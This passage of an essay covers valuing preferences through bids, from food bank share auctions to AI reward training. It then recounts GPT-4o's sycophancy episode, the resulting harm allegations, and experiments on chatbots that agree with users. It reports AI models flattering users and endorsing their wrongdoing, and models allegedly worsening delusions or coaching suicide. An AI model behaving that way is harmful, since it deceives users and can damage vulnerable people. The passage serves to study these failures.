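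Bids for the same food at different distances show what a share is worth in dollars. Driving a truck an extra mile costs about 80 cents. Suppose a food bank in Chicago bids 3,000 shares for potatoes in Iowa but only 2,400 for the same potatoes in Colorado, and the Colorado trip is 750 miles longer. (The bids and the mileage are invented.) The extra driving costs $600, so 600 shares are worth $600 to the food bank. Using this kind of reasoning, the essay estimates that the value of the food rose by 25 per cent, or about $70 million a year. The 2022 paper's estimates are 21 per cent and $115 million.

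The estimates all indicate that food banks gained, but the size of the gain is sensitive to the method. The 2016 draft put it at almost one extra pound of food for every pound allocated by auction, several times the published figure. Altmann simulated the old queue using preferences he had inferred from bids, and found that the gain from the auctions was equivalent to 32.7 per cent more food. An earlier version of his paper put the gain at 17.1 per cent. To add up gains across food banks, he has to assume that their valuations of individual loads vary equally once his model has accounted for the features of each load.

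Altmann attributes 48 per cent of the gain to food banks seeing many loads at once rather than one at a time, and 36 per cent to their being able to bid more for loads they wanted more. In his simulation of the queue, food banks were about three times as willing to accept any load they were offered, because they did not know when the next offer would come. A charity may therefore be able to get much of the benefit that people credit to prices by collecting its offers and showing them together.

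### The "little guys"

The committee worried most about small food banks, some of which have only a couple of employees. Members feared that the details of a market would favour stronger food banks, and they addressed each risk separately.

| Worry | Provision | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Large food banks could have someone watch the screen and outbid others at the last second | Sealed bids, with all loads posted at least two hours ahead | 97% of food banks won a load within seven months |
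| A whole truckload is too much | Several food banks can bid together | 1.2% to 2% of winning bids were joint |
| The best loads cost more than a small food bank's balance | Interest-free credit for food banks with a Goal Factor below the median | Credit featured in 4% of winning bids at first, and about 11% from 2008 to 2011 |
| Directors had never bid online | A three-month rehearsal, and an employee of Feeding America who could bid for them | Food banks used the employee only as holiday cover |
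| The formula misses some hardship, such as a factory closing | A committee of three directors to hear appeals | Nobody had appealed by 2017 |

Small food banks used credit mainly to buy expensive foods such as pasta and prepared meals. Prendergast reports that they acquired 72 per cent more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. He reads the lack of appeals as a sign of satisfaction, although directors who expected to lose might not have appealed. Altmann, who had no part in the design, estimates that 87.9 per cent of food banks were better off than under the queue, and finds none that was worse off by a statistically significant amount. Arnold became one of the system's keenest users and bought mostly the cheaper foods.

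### Budgets, managers and donors

Somebody still has to decide how many shares each food bank gets, and the auctions cannot correct a mistake in that decision. If the Goal Factor leaves out half the poor people in an area, the food bank there gets too few shares and bids less for everything, and its low bids look like those of a food bank with full shelves. In Weitzman's terms, shares reduce the variation in the value of money that causes a market's errors, but only to the extent that the formula measures need correctly.

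Food banks with different budgets also bid on truckloads of the same size. In November 2025, a food bank in central Missouri was looking for baby formula after a government shutdown had disrupted the usual supply. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025) reports that the Missouri food bank won a load of snacks for 3,000 shares but lost the formula to a food bank in New York that bid 40,000, more than Missouri had in its account. New York may have bid more because it had more babies in need or because it had a larger balance. Credit and joint bids are meant for such cases, but they do not remove the difference in budgets.

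Food bank managers place the bids, not the people who eat the food. A manager's bid reflects what they think clients need, what the warehouse can hold, and what transport will cost in real dollars. Food banks with money for trucks therefore still have an advantage. Fizzy drinks sell for very little because they are heavy and have little nutritional value, though Prendergast notes that clients often love them. The price is good evidence of what managers want to collect, but weaker evidence of what a family would choose.

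Food banks can spend their shares only in the auctions, so they will save them only if they expect something better later. Prendergast thinks the system works because more than a million pounds of food come in every day and the food banks expect to keep bidding for years. If there were only one auction, each food bank would bid its whole balance, as voters do with their credits when there is only one issue.

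For the same reason, Feeding America cannot use shares to pay a cereal maker to donate more. In the earlier example, a scrap dealer stripped his old tinplate when tin rose to $26, but a cereal maker earns nothing from a high price in shares. At most, Feeding America's staff can use that price to decide which companies to call. According to Chicago Booth, when discount stores began to buy surplus food for real money, the quality of donations fell and some of the wealthier food banks largely stopped bidding, which led Prendergast and his colleagues to review the design.

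## Asking people what a better AI answer is worth

A food bank that badly needs cereal can offer more shares for it, but the people who judge answers for AI developers usually can't show how strongly they prefer one answer. They read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and their choice counts the same whether they care a lot or hardly at all. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, propose asking them how much money the better answer would be worth.

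### One win per comparison

Preference fine-tuning comes after a language model has learned to write by predicting text. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer collects prompts, generates two answers to each, and pays labellers to choose between them. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that labellers chose. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

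Each choice is a piece of ordinal data, which shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much. The reward model still produces scores that look like measurements of strength. They come from the Bradley–Terry formula, which ties the gap between two scores, r(y) − r(y′), to the share of people who choose answer y over answer y′:

share choosing y = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))).

If 73 per cent choose y, the gap is 1. If 95 per cent do, it is about 3.

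Whitfill and Slocum object that this share does not measure how much an improvement matters. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the formula gives both improvements the same gap. Most real datasets also contain only one judgement of each pair, so the share can't be observed.

In one illustration, model A corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B is better on two other prompts, by 0.2 each. B wins two of the three comparisons, although A is far better overall.

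This matters because training that improves some answers can make others worse, so a developer may not be able to have the best answer to every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum tracked a model's error on 100 comparisons that were not used in its training. The average error fell, but the error on 27 of the comparisons rose. Some of those 27 may be cases where what the model learned did not carry over, rather than real trade-offs.

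### Two developers with identical data

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that sees only choices can always find the model a developer likes best. The proof needs just two models, which differ on two prompts. Suppose the first gives a better warning about a drug, and the second writes a better birthday poem. (The prompts and the figures are invented.)

A hospital and a greeting-card company are choosing between these models. They agree that the first model gives the better warning and the second writes the better poem. The hospital values the better warning at 10 and the better poem at 1, so it prefers the first model. The card company's values are the other way round, so it prefers the second.

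Labellers working for either client would produce the same data, one win for each model. An algorithm given this data must return the same model for both clients, so either the hospital or the card company would get the wrong one. Collecting more choices wouldn't help, because they would repeat the same results.

The theorem shows that an algorithm must fail for some developer, but not how often this happens or how bad the failure is. The proof also assumes that labellers always pick the answer they like better. If they sometimes pick the other one, their inconsistency may reveal something about how strong their preference is.

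### Training on bids

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask each labeller for w, the most they would pay to get the better answer rather than the worse one. The reward model then learns scores that make the sum of

(r(y′) − r(y) − w)²

as small as possible, where y′ is now the better answer. A bid of 5 asks for a score gap of 5, so that one such improvement is worth exactly five improvements with a bid of 1. They prove that with enough data, choosing the model with the highest average score always gives the developer its favourite among those available. The proof assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the bidder however much he or she has already spent.

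Their experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much more likely the trained model is to give it than the original model was. Ordinary DPO minimises log(1 + e^−d), where d is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. The new version minimises (d − w)² instead.

When training starts, d is 0 for every pair. Ordinary DPO then pushes equally hard on all of them, because the slope of its formula at that point is always ½ in size. In the new version the slope is 2w in size, so the push is proportional to the bid. One labeller bid 6.34 for a proper list of common data structures over a spreadsheet error message. Another pair, two accurate explanations of "nuclear family" that differed in formality, drew a bid of 0.13. On the same scale, training would push about 49 times as hard on the first pair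 as on the second. The new version also stops widening the gap once it reaches w, whereas ordinary DPO keeps widening it, ever more gently, even for a trivial improvement.

The bids came from five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers earning about $15 an hour. They judged more than 25,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where users compare AI models, and from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. Adding a bid made each judgement take roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer. In part of the work, the labellers compared each improvement with a reference improvement worth 1 instead of valuing it in money.

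When several labellers judged the same small set, they agreed about 67 per cent of the time. They earned bonuses for agreeing, which gave them a reason to guess the others' answers instead of reporting their own valuations.

### What the bids changed

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so a labeller could judge each model as a whole. For each prompt, the labeller chose an answer and placed a bid, then named the better model overall. In 401 trials, training on bids favoured the labeller's preferred model 90.3 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent for training on choices.

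The two methods disagreed in only 48 trials. Bids gave an acceptable result in 44 of these and choices in 16, with ties counting for both, so the whole difference between the methods is 28 trials. This is good evidence that a person's bids contain information about their own trade-offs. It also suggests that the failure described in the theorem is not very common, since counting wins alone was right five times out of six. The result may be somewhat inflated, because Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several designs and expanded this one after it looked promising.

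A second test replaced the labellers with an existing reward model and treated its scores as the truth. Training on the exact score gaps led to average scores 50 per cent higher than training only on which answer scored higher. But these labels contained no human error, so the test shows the most that cardinal data (data on how much better one answer is than another) could achieve.

For the third test, Whitfill and Slocum trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on the real bids. The first four rows below show how often the trained model favoured the answer that the labeller preferred. Another AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sorted the pairs by whether the two answers differed in substance or in style.

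| | Trained on choices | Trained on bids |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All pairs, weighted by bid | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of test prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on bids shifted the model's successes towards the pairs that labellers cared about and away from style, as the theory predicts, but did not make the model right more often. The size of the effect is much less certain. Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for this test, and both versions lost to GPT-4 more than nine times out of ten. The results also depend heavily on β, a setting that controls how far the model may move from the original. The table uses a β of 0.1. With 0.01, the first row becomes 50 per cent for choices and 65 per cent for bids. With 0.25, it becomes 34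 per cent for both, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

### Five labellers and one developer

Nobody paid the amounts they bid. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research to support the view that real and hypothetical bids are not very different. Exaggeration also doesn't affect the ranking of the models if it is uniform. If a labeller doubles every bid, all the score gaps double and the ranking stays the same. But the results could be distorted if people exaggerate more about some improvements than others, for instance by naming a large sum for a safety fix because it sounds responsible.

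The labellers were also bidding on answers to other people's questions. Someone who takes the drug knows how much harm a missing warning could do, but a freelancer reading the conversation later has to imagine it. The bids therefore reflect what the labellers think is important, and may miss the dispersed knowledge that users would bring to the same decision.

Whitfill and Slocum avoid comparing one person's wishes with another's by making the developer's own preference the target. The labellers stand in for the developer, so it is only a nuisance if one of them bids higher than another across the board. To remove this difference, Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each labeller's bids by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. Suppose three labellers bid on the same two improvements (the figures are invented):

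| Labeller | Benefit of each improvement (v) | Value of a dollar (λ) | Bids (v/λ) | Bids after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 2 and 6 | 1 | $2 and $6 | 1 and 3 |
| Omar | 2 and 6 | 0.5 | $4 and $12 | 1 and 3 |
| Petra | 4 and 12 | 1 | $4 and $12 | 1 and 3 |

Omar and Petra make the same bids, Omar because he is richer than Nadia and Petra because she cares twice as much as Nadia does. The division corrects for Omar's wealth, but it also removes the effect of Petra's stronger feelings, much as equal voting credits do. A developer can still learn which improvements matter more than others, but not which users an improvement would help most.

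### When users want different things

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on training AI with feedback from people who disagree. Part of it covers whether wavering between answers reveals strength of preference. In the Bradley–Terry formula, people who care more choose more consistently. Strength of preference can therefore be recovered from how often each answer is chosen when one person judges the same pair many times, but this can fail when the data mix different people.

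Suppose each person's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and the chance of choosing one answer over another is 1/(1 + e^−ηg), where g is the difference in benefit and η, here 10, measures how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. Of the people who ask about a drug, 40 per cent take it themselves. They get 1 more benefit from an answer that warns about alcohol than from a friendlier answer without the warning, so they choose the warning almost every time. The other 60 per cent get 0.2 more benefit from the friendlier answer and choose it 88 per cent of the time.

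The friendlier answer then wins about 53 per cent of comparisons, and standard training gives it the higher score. Yet the warning is better on average by 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28. The people who need the warning can't show how much more it matters to them, because nobody can choose an answer more than 100 per cent of the time. The same 53 per cent would result if everyone preferred the friendlier answer by about 0.01, and in that case it would be the right one to give. The developer can't tell from the data which situation applies.

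Researchers call the possible loss "distortion". To calculate it, they take the worst case that fits the data and divide the highest average benefit any answer could give by the average benefit of the answer that training selects. With a distortion of 5, people might be getting only a fifth of the possible benefit. Halpern and colleagues present a 2025 result by Gölz and colleagues on standard training without the penalty for moving away from the original model. As η increases, the worst-case distortion of this training grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². It grows because, at a high η, people choose consistently even when they hardly care.

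No method can keep the worst case below about η/2 if each person makes only one comparison. A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves this limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that wins at least half its comparisons against any other mixture, without using scores. These results are all worst cases, so they don't show how much benefit ordinary training loses in practice. They also depend on adding one person's benefit to another's, an assumption that Whitfill and Slocum avoid.

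There are other ways to get more information besides asking about money. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that, under some conditions, asking each person to make two comparisons instead of one is enough to work out how preferences vary across the population. The time someone takes to choose can also be a clue to how strongly they feel.

### A week's subscription

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, asked people to bid on AI models they had just used themselves. The 530 participants, from 52 countries, had all rated AI answers for an earlier study in 2023. Two years later, each of them talked to four models:

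- a base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters
- the same model after fine-tuning on everyone's earlier ratings pooled together
- a version with similar fine-tuning that also learned a short code for each participant from that person's own ratings
- a Llama model without this fine-tuning that received a written description of the participant in its instructions

The models had neutral names such as "Model A" and appeared in random positions. Participants had four rounds of conversation, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. After each round they ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100 and then bid between $0 and $10 for a week's subscription to each.

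Participants bid under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, a 1964 method meant to make it in people's interest to bid what something is worth to them. The researchers told participants that they would pick one of the four models at random and compare the bid for it with the cost of providing the service. Participants who had bid at least that cost would get the subscription and pay the cost rather than their bid, while those who had bid less would get nothing and pay nothing.

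Suppose a week's subscription to one of the models is worth $5 to someone. If it costs $4, a bid of $5 gets her the subscription and leaves her $1 better off, while a bid of $3 loses her that gain. If it costs $6, a bid of $7 makes her pay $6 for something worth $5 to her. Her bid decides whether she buys but has no effect on the price, so she can never do better than bidding $5. Food banks in Feeding America's auctions pay what they bid, so they don't have this reason to bid their full value.

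Kirk and colleagues call the bids hypothetical. No subscriptions were actually for sale, as the researchers explained at the end, so participants had a reason to bid honestly only if they believed the instructions.

The average bid was $2.96, and 18 per cent of bids were zero. The table compares the other three models with the base model.

| | Rating (0–100) | Weekly bid |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with individual code | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
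| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Description in the instructions | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Pooled ratings account for about three-quarters of the highest premium. The extra 10 cents for individual tailoring could be due to chance. Most of the premium therefore seems to reflect preferences these participants shared, and knowledge that only the individual has seems to explain less of it than one might expect.

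### Bids, ratings and behaviour

Bids and ratings picked the same favourite 72.3 per cent of the time, more than any other pair of measures in the study. This may be partly because participants set the sliders for their bids soon after those for their ratings. The bids ranked the models in the same order as the ratings, so they added little information.

The bids did vary more from person to person than the ratings. After allowing for the model, the topic and technical errors, steady differences between participants account for 62 per cent of the remaining variation in bids, compared with 23 per cent for ratings. Some people bid high for everything. They may have been richer, keener on AI or confused about the procedure. Each correct answer to a practice question about what a buyer would pay went with a bid about 50 cents lower, though the premiums stayed the same.

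Kirk and colleagues do not relate the bids to income or country, although the value of a dollar varies widely among people in 52 countries. They adjust for each person's general level of bidding but, unlike Whitfill and Slocum, do not divide by the spread of that person's bids. One rich participant who would pay $4 more for a model could therefore outweigh four others who would each pay 50 cents less, producing an average premium of 40 cents. This is unlikely to explain the order in the table, because the order is the same in the rankings, which count everyone equally.

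People's behaviour agreed much less with their stated preferences. The researchers recorded which model each person wrote to first after the opening answers, and how much they wrote to each. These signals matched the favourite from ratings, rankings or bids only about 30 to 39 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for random picks among four models. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to what people valued, at least in conversations that could be as short as two minutes and had to include all four models.

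Kirk and colleagues also tested whether an AI model could answer in people's place. They gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and four conversations, and asked it to rank the models. Its rankings closely matched those of the group as a whole, but it identified an individual's favourite only 40 per cent of the time. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was already an old model by 2026, and Kirk and colleagues expect better simulation methods to improve on this result. Still, it shows that a method can predict the average well and miss much of what each person would say.

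### What people rewarded

Another AI model scored all the answers from 1 to 10 on several traits. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 higher than the others on sycophancy, which here means flattery, too much agreement and avoiding disagreement. They also scored 0.63 higher on acting like a friend and 0.46 higher on giving specific, tailored content. Their answers were longer, and each extra 100 characters in a first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose it.

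Among answers of similar length, ratings were 2.25 points higher for each additional point of sycophancy and 4.88 points higher for each additional point of specificity. The two fine-tuned models averaged about 7 points more than the other two. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that sycophancy accounts for about 1 of those 7 points and specificity for about 2. These are correlations, so they do not prove that flattery made participants like the answers more.

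Bids probably would not solve this problem. Someone who enjoys flattery can truthfully offer more money for it, and the bids mostly favoured the same models as the ratings. The more people liked flattery, the more training on bids would reinforce it. Kirk and colleagues warn that traits which win approval in a short test may harm people who use these models for months or years, but their experiment took 52 minutes on average and did not measure such effects.

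## GPT-4o and the users who paid to keep it

In the PRISM-X experiment, the models that people rated highest and bid the most for also flattered them more, but nobody spent any money and sessions averaged less than an hour. GPT-4o, which OpenAI made the standard model in ChatGPT in May 2024, left a much longer record. OpenAI trained it partly on its users' reactions, and when the company tried to remove it, some of those users paid to keep it.

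### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, safe, in line with OpenAI's published rules for its models, and liked by users. An update that reached all users on 25 April 2025 added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked useful alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

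Invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer scores higher overall when 0.3(1 − w) > 0.5w, or w < 0.375. Raising w from 0.3 to 0.45 therefore reverses the ranking. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though the main signal's scores have not changed.

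Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the test preferred one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH validated people too readily and did too much to keep them talking. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released HH because of the good user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

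Other users disliked the update immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the episode, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

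The people in the A/B test and the people who complained may have had similar tastes. Praise in a single answer is pleasant, and the user has little reason to doubt it. Only after the release could users compare answers and find that ChatGPT calls everyone a genius, which makes the praise worthless.

The rollback did not end the problem. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and these included the March version that the rollback restored. OpenAI kept that version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones.

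### Daily users and side-by-side choices

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. Some colleagues were used to judging their work by how impressive a demonstration was, and asked why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. A spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, defended the measure, saying that people return because ChatGPT is useful to them.

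OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on people's choices between answers. Low (2025), in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reprints a Wall Street Journal report on this by Sam Schechner and colleagues. Millions of times a day, OpenAI showed ChatGPT users two answers side by side and asked which they preferred. People who worked on the model said that early versions with a lot of this training hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models. One of these people described the increase in daily users as a "wow" bump. Some staff had warned that relying too heavily on such choices could make the model unsafe.

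In this case, training on users' choices made the model more popular without making it much more capable. That could still be an improvement, since a person may reasonably want a warmer or clearer answer that contains the same facts. But the engineers could not tell from the choices how much of the gain in popularity came from clarity and how much from flattery.

### Removed in August, retired in February

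In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Many users found the new model cold. One wrote to Altman that the upgrade had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate as a friend". Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports that OpenAI relented within 24 hours after requests from paying customers. The company brought GPT-4o back only for subscribers. OpenAI (2026) said that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

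OpenAI was also worried about losing users. In October, Turley told all employees that the safer new version wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. In early December, Altman declared a "code red", OpenAI's highest level of internal urgency. Jacobs (2025), in *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT*, lists personalisation, speed and a wider range of questions among its aims, and says OpenAI postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents. According to the Journal report in Low, Altman also called for "better use of user signals" in his memo and said OpenAI should top rankings like LM Arena.

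Seven months earlier, OpenAI had blamed this kind of feedback for the failed update. The company said it had since changed its training so that user feedback could not have too much influence, and that it balanced this feedback with expert review. Using the feedback more could be reasonable if those safeguards worked, but a rise in daily users would not show whether they did.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) adds that business and education customers could use it in their own customised chatbots until 3 April. Another reason was the model's potential for harm, which OpenAI officials said in internal meetings they found hard to contain, according to a Wall Street Journal article from February 2026 reprinted by Mint.

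The 0.1 per cent figure comes from OpenAI, and the Journal noted that it could still amount to hundreds of thousands of people. It is a share of all users, although by then only people who paid at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it from a sub-menu for every new chat. If 5 per cent of users paid (an invented figure), 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who could choose the model.

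### What OpenAI could learn from each signal

A demand signal is anything customers do that tells a seller what they want. Over these months OpenAI received five kinds of demand signal about GPT-4o.

| Signal | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two answers a user liked better | How much better, or how the advice turned out |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Whether a user who bothered to click was pleased | What everyone else thought |
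| Return visit | That someone wanted to use ChatGPT again | Whether they came for help, from habit or because they were lonely |
| Subscription | That a paid plan was worth at least its price to someone | How much of that value came from GPT-4o |
| Protest | That some people cared a great deal | How many others cared, or whether the model was good for them |

Managers usually see the first three signals as averages, which can hide a small group with strong feelings, like the minority of users in the earlier example who badly needed a warning about a drug.

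Users' protests and payments showed OpenAI that such a group existed. When Altman answered users' questions online in October, questions about GPT-4o overwhelmed all others, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions about its retirement. Signing a petition takes little effort, so it is weaker evidence of strong feeling than continuing to pay for a model that OpenAI had made awkward to reach.

Even the payments are hard to interpret, because a subscription covers much more than one model. For example, three people might each pay $20 a month. Alice values the rest of the plan at $30 and GPT-4o at nothing. Bruno values the rest at $30 and GPT-4o at $50, and Carla values the rest at $12 and GPT-4o at $10. When OpenAI removes GPT-4o, only Carla cancels, although Bruno valued it five times as much as she did. A separate charge for GPT-4o would have revealed the difference, much as separate certificates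 helped the traders in Plott and Sunder's markets. It would still have missed anyone who was as attached to the model as Bruno but could not afford to pay.

None of the five signals measured what happened to users later. People choose an answer for the comfort it gives them now and the later effects they expect. Suppose a man gets 5 units of comfort from reading that he was right to quarrel with a friend, then unexpectedly loses 8 when the friendship ends. A woman gets only 1 unit from a more candid answer, but it leads her to apologise, and she unexpectedly gains 8. He is more likely to click thumbs-up, come back and subscribe, even though his conversation left him 3 units worse off and hers left her 9 better off.

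After the April update, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help with people who come to regret a conversation, but not with someone who is still deluded and grateful to the chatbot months later.

### Users who felt saved and families who sued

Users may also know about benefits that OpenAI cannot see. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt in April 2025. He says it also helped him manage chronic pain and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said her AI companion had made her more confident and comfortable. She feared that removing GPT-4o could itself lead to suicides.

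Other people blame GPT-4o for serious harm. By February 2026 a California judge had decided to consolidate 13 lawsuits against OpenAI. They concerned ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed another person. In one suit, filed in January, a mother alleges that GPT-4o coached her child towards suicide. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, and said that most involved GPT-4o.

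Some doctors think chatbots can trigger or worsen delusions by agreeing with people who are already vulnerable. OpenAI and others reply that nobody has established how much the chatbots contribute, or whether the same people would have become ill anyway. The lawsuits had not settled this when OpenAI retired the model. Estrella's account has the same problem, since nobody can know what he would have done that night without GPT-4o. The people giving both kinds of testimony also have a strong reason to speak, so counting the stories on each side would not show which effect was more common.

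In October 2025 OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent showed possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI had no comparison group, so its estimates do not measure how many of these people would have had the same symptoms without a chatbot. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because 5 to 15 per cent of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

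In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* cautions that these correlations do not prove that heavy use caused the worse outcomes, and lonely people may turn to chatbots more. Whatever the cause, a company that measures success by return visits or heavy use will tend to count the users who are doing worst as successes.

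### Experiments with an agreeing chatbot

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of a chatbot's agreement from the prior condition of the people who seek it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them.

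Cheng and colleagues say that, across their three datasets, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. This seems to be a gap in percentage points, because the human rate in the Reddit posts was zero by construction. In the other two datasets, the calculation also excludes answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's action, which were most of a typical model's answers. They tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, so the problem was older than the April update, and it also affected other companies' models.

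Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects on people. In the first two, participants imagined being the writer of a Reddit post about a dispute in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be wrong. Each participant read one reply, which either took the writer's side or agreed with the Reddit users. The first experiment also compared a warm tone with a neutral one, and the second told some participants that a human had written the reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages.

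The table gives the estimated effect of the agreeing replies compared with the critical ones, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, stated author varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
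| Stated likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75 per cent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an agreeing one. The agreeing replies mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain the difference. Neither a warm tone nor the supposed author of a reply changed its effect on people's judgement of the dispute.

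People also found it hard to recognise sycophancy. Stanford University (2026) explains that the models seldom wrote outright that a user was right and tended to express approval in neutral, academic language. When one user asked about deceiving a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, a model answered that this seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

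The live chat is closest to ordinary use, but it had no neutral or balanced chatbot, which matters for the last row of the table. According to an earlier version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Part of the difference may therefore come from people being put off by a chatbot that condemned them whatever they had done. Also, no one independently judged who was at fault in these real conflicts, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right.

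Participants also only stated an intention to return. Minutes after a single conversation, they rated how likely they were to use the model again for similar questions, and nobody checked whether they did. OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 recorded actual daily returns and found the same pattern, though HH differed from the other versions in more than its flattery. Together the two findings make it likely that agreement brings people back. In the experiments, it could also make people less willing to repair a quarrel, at least in the short run. This is an average effect, and some users do reconcile, as Estrella did with his parents.

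Researchers also dispute how often an AI system should agree with people. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised questions about the study in a letter to *Science*. The blog Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes Meng describing sycophancy as a "predictable by-product" of training on signals from users. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and her co-authors accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same system as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. Reddit users' judgments may be too harsh a standard for someone who wants comfort after a bad day, but they are a better one for someone who asks whether they owe a friend an apology.

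Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will reduce the harm, since users prefer the models that cause it. The history of GPT-4o partly supports them. Customers complained about the April update, whose flattery was obvious enough to be ridiculous, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In August, OpenAI responded to further complaints by restoring a model whose flattery was milder and, for some customers, welcome.

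### How OpenAI measured the replacements

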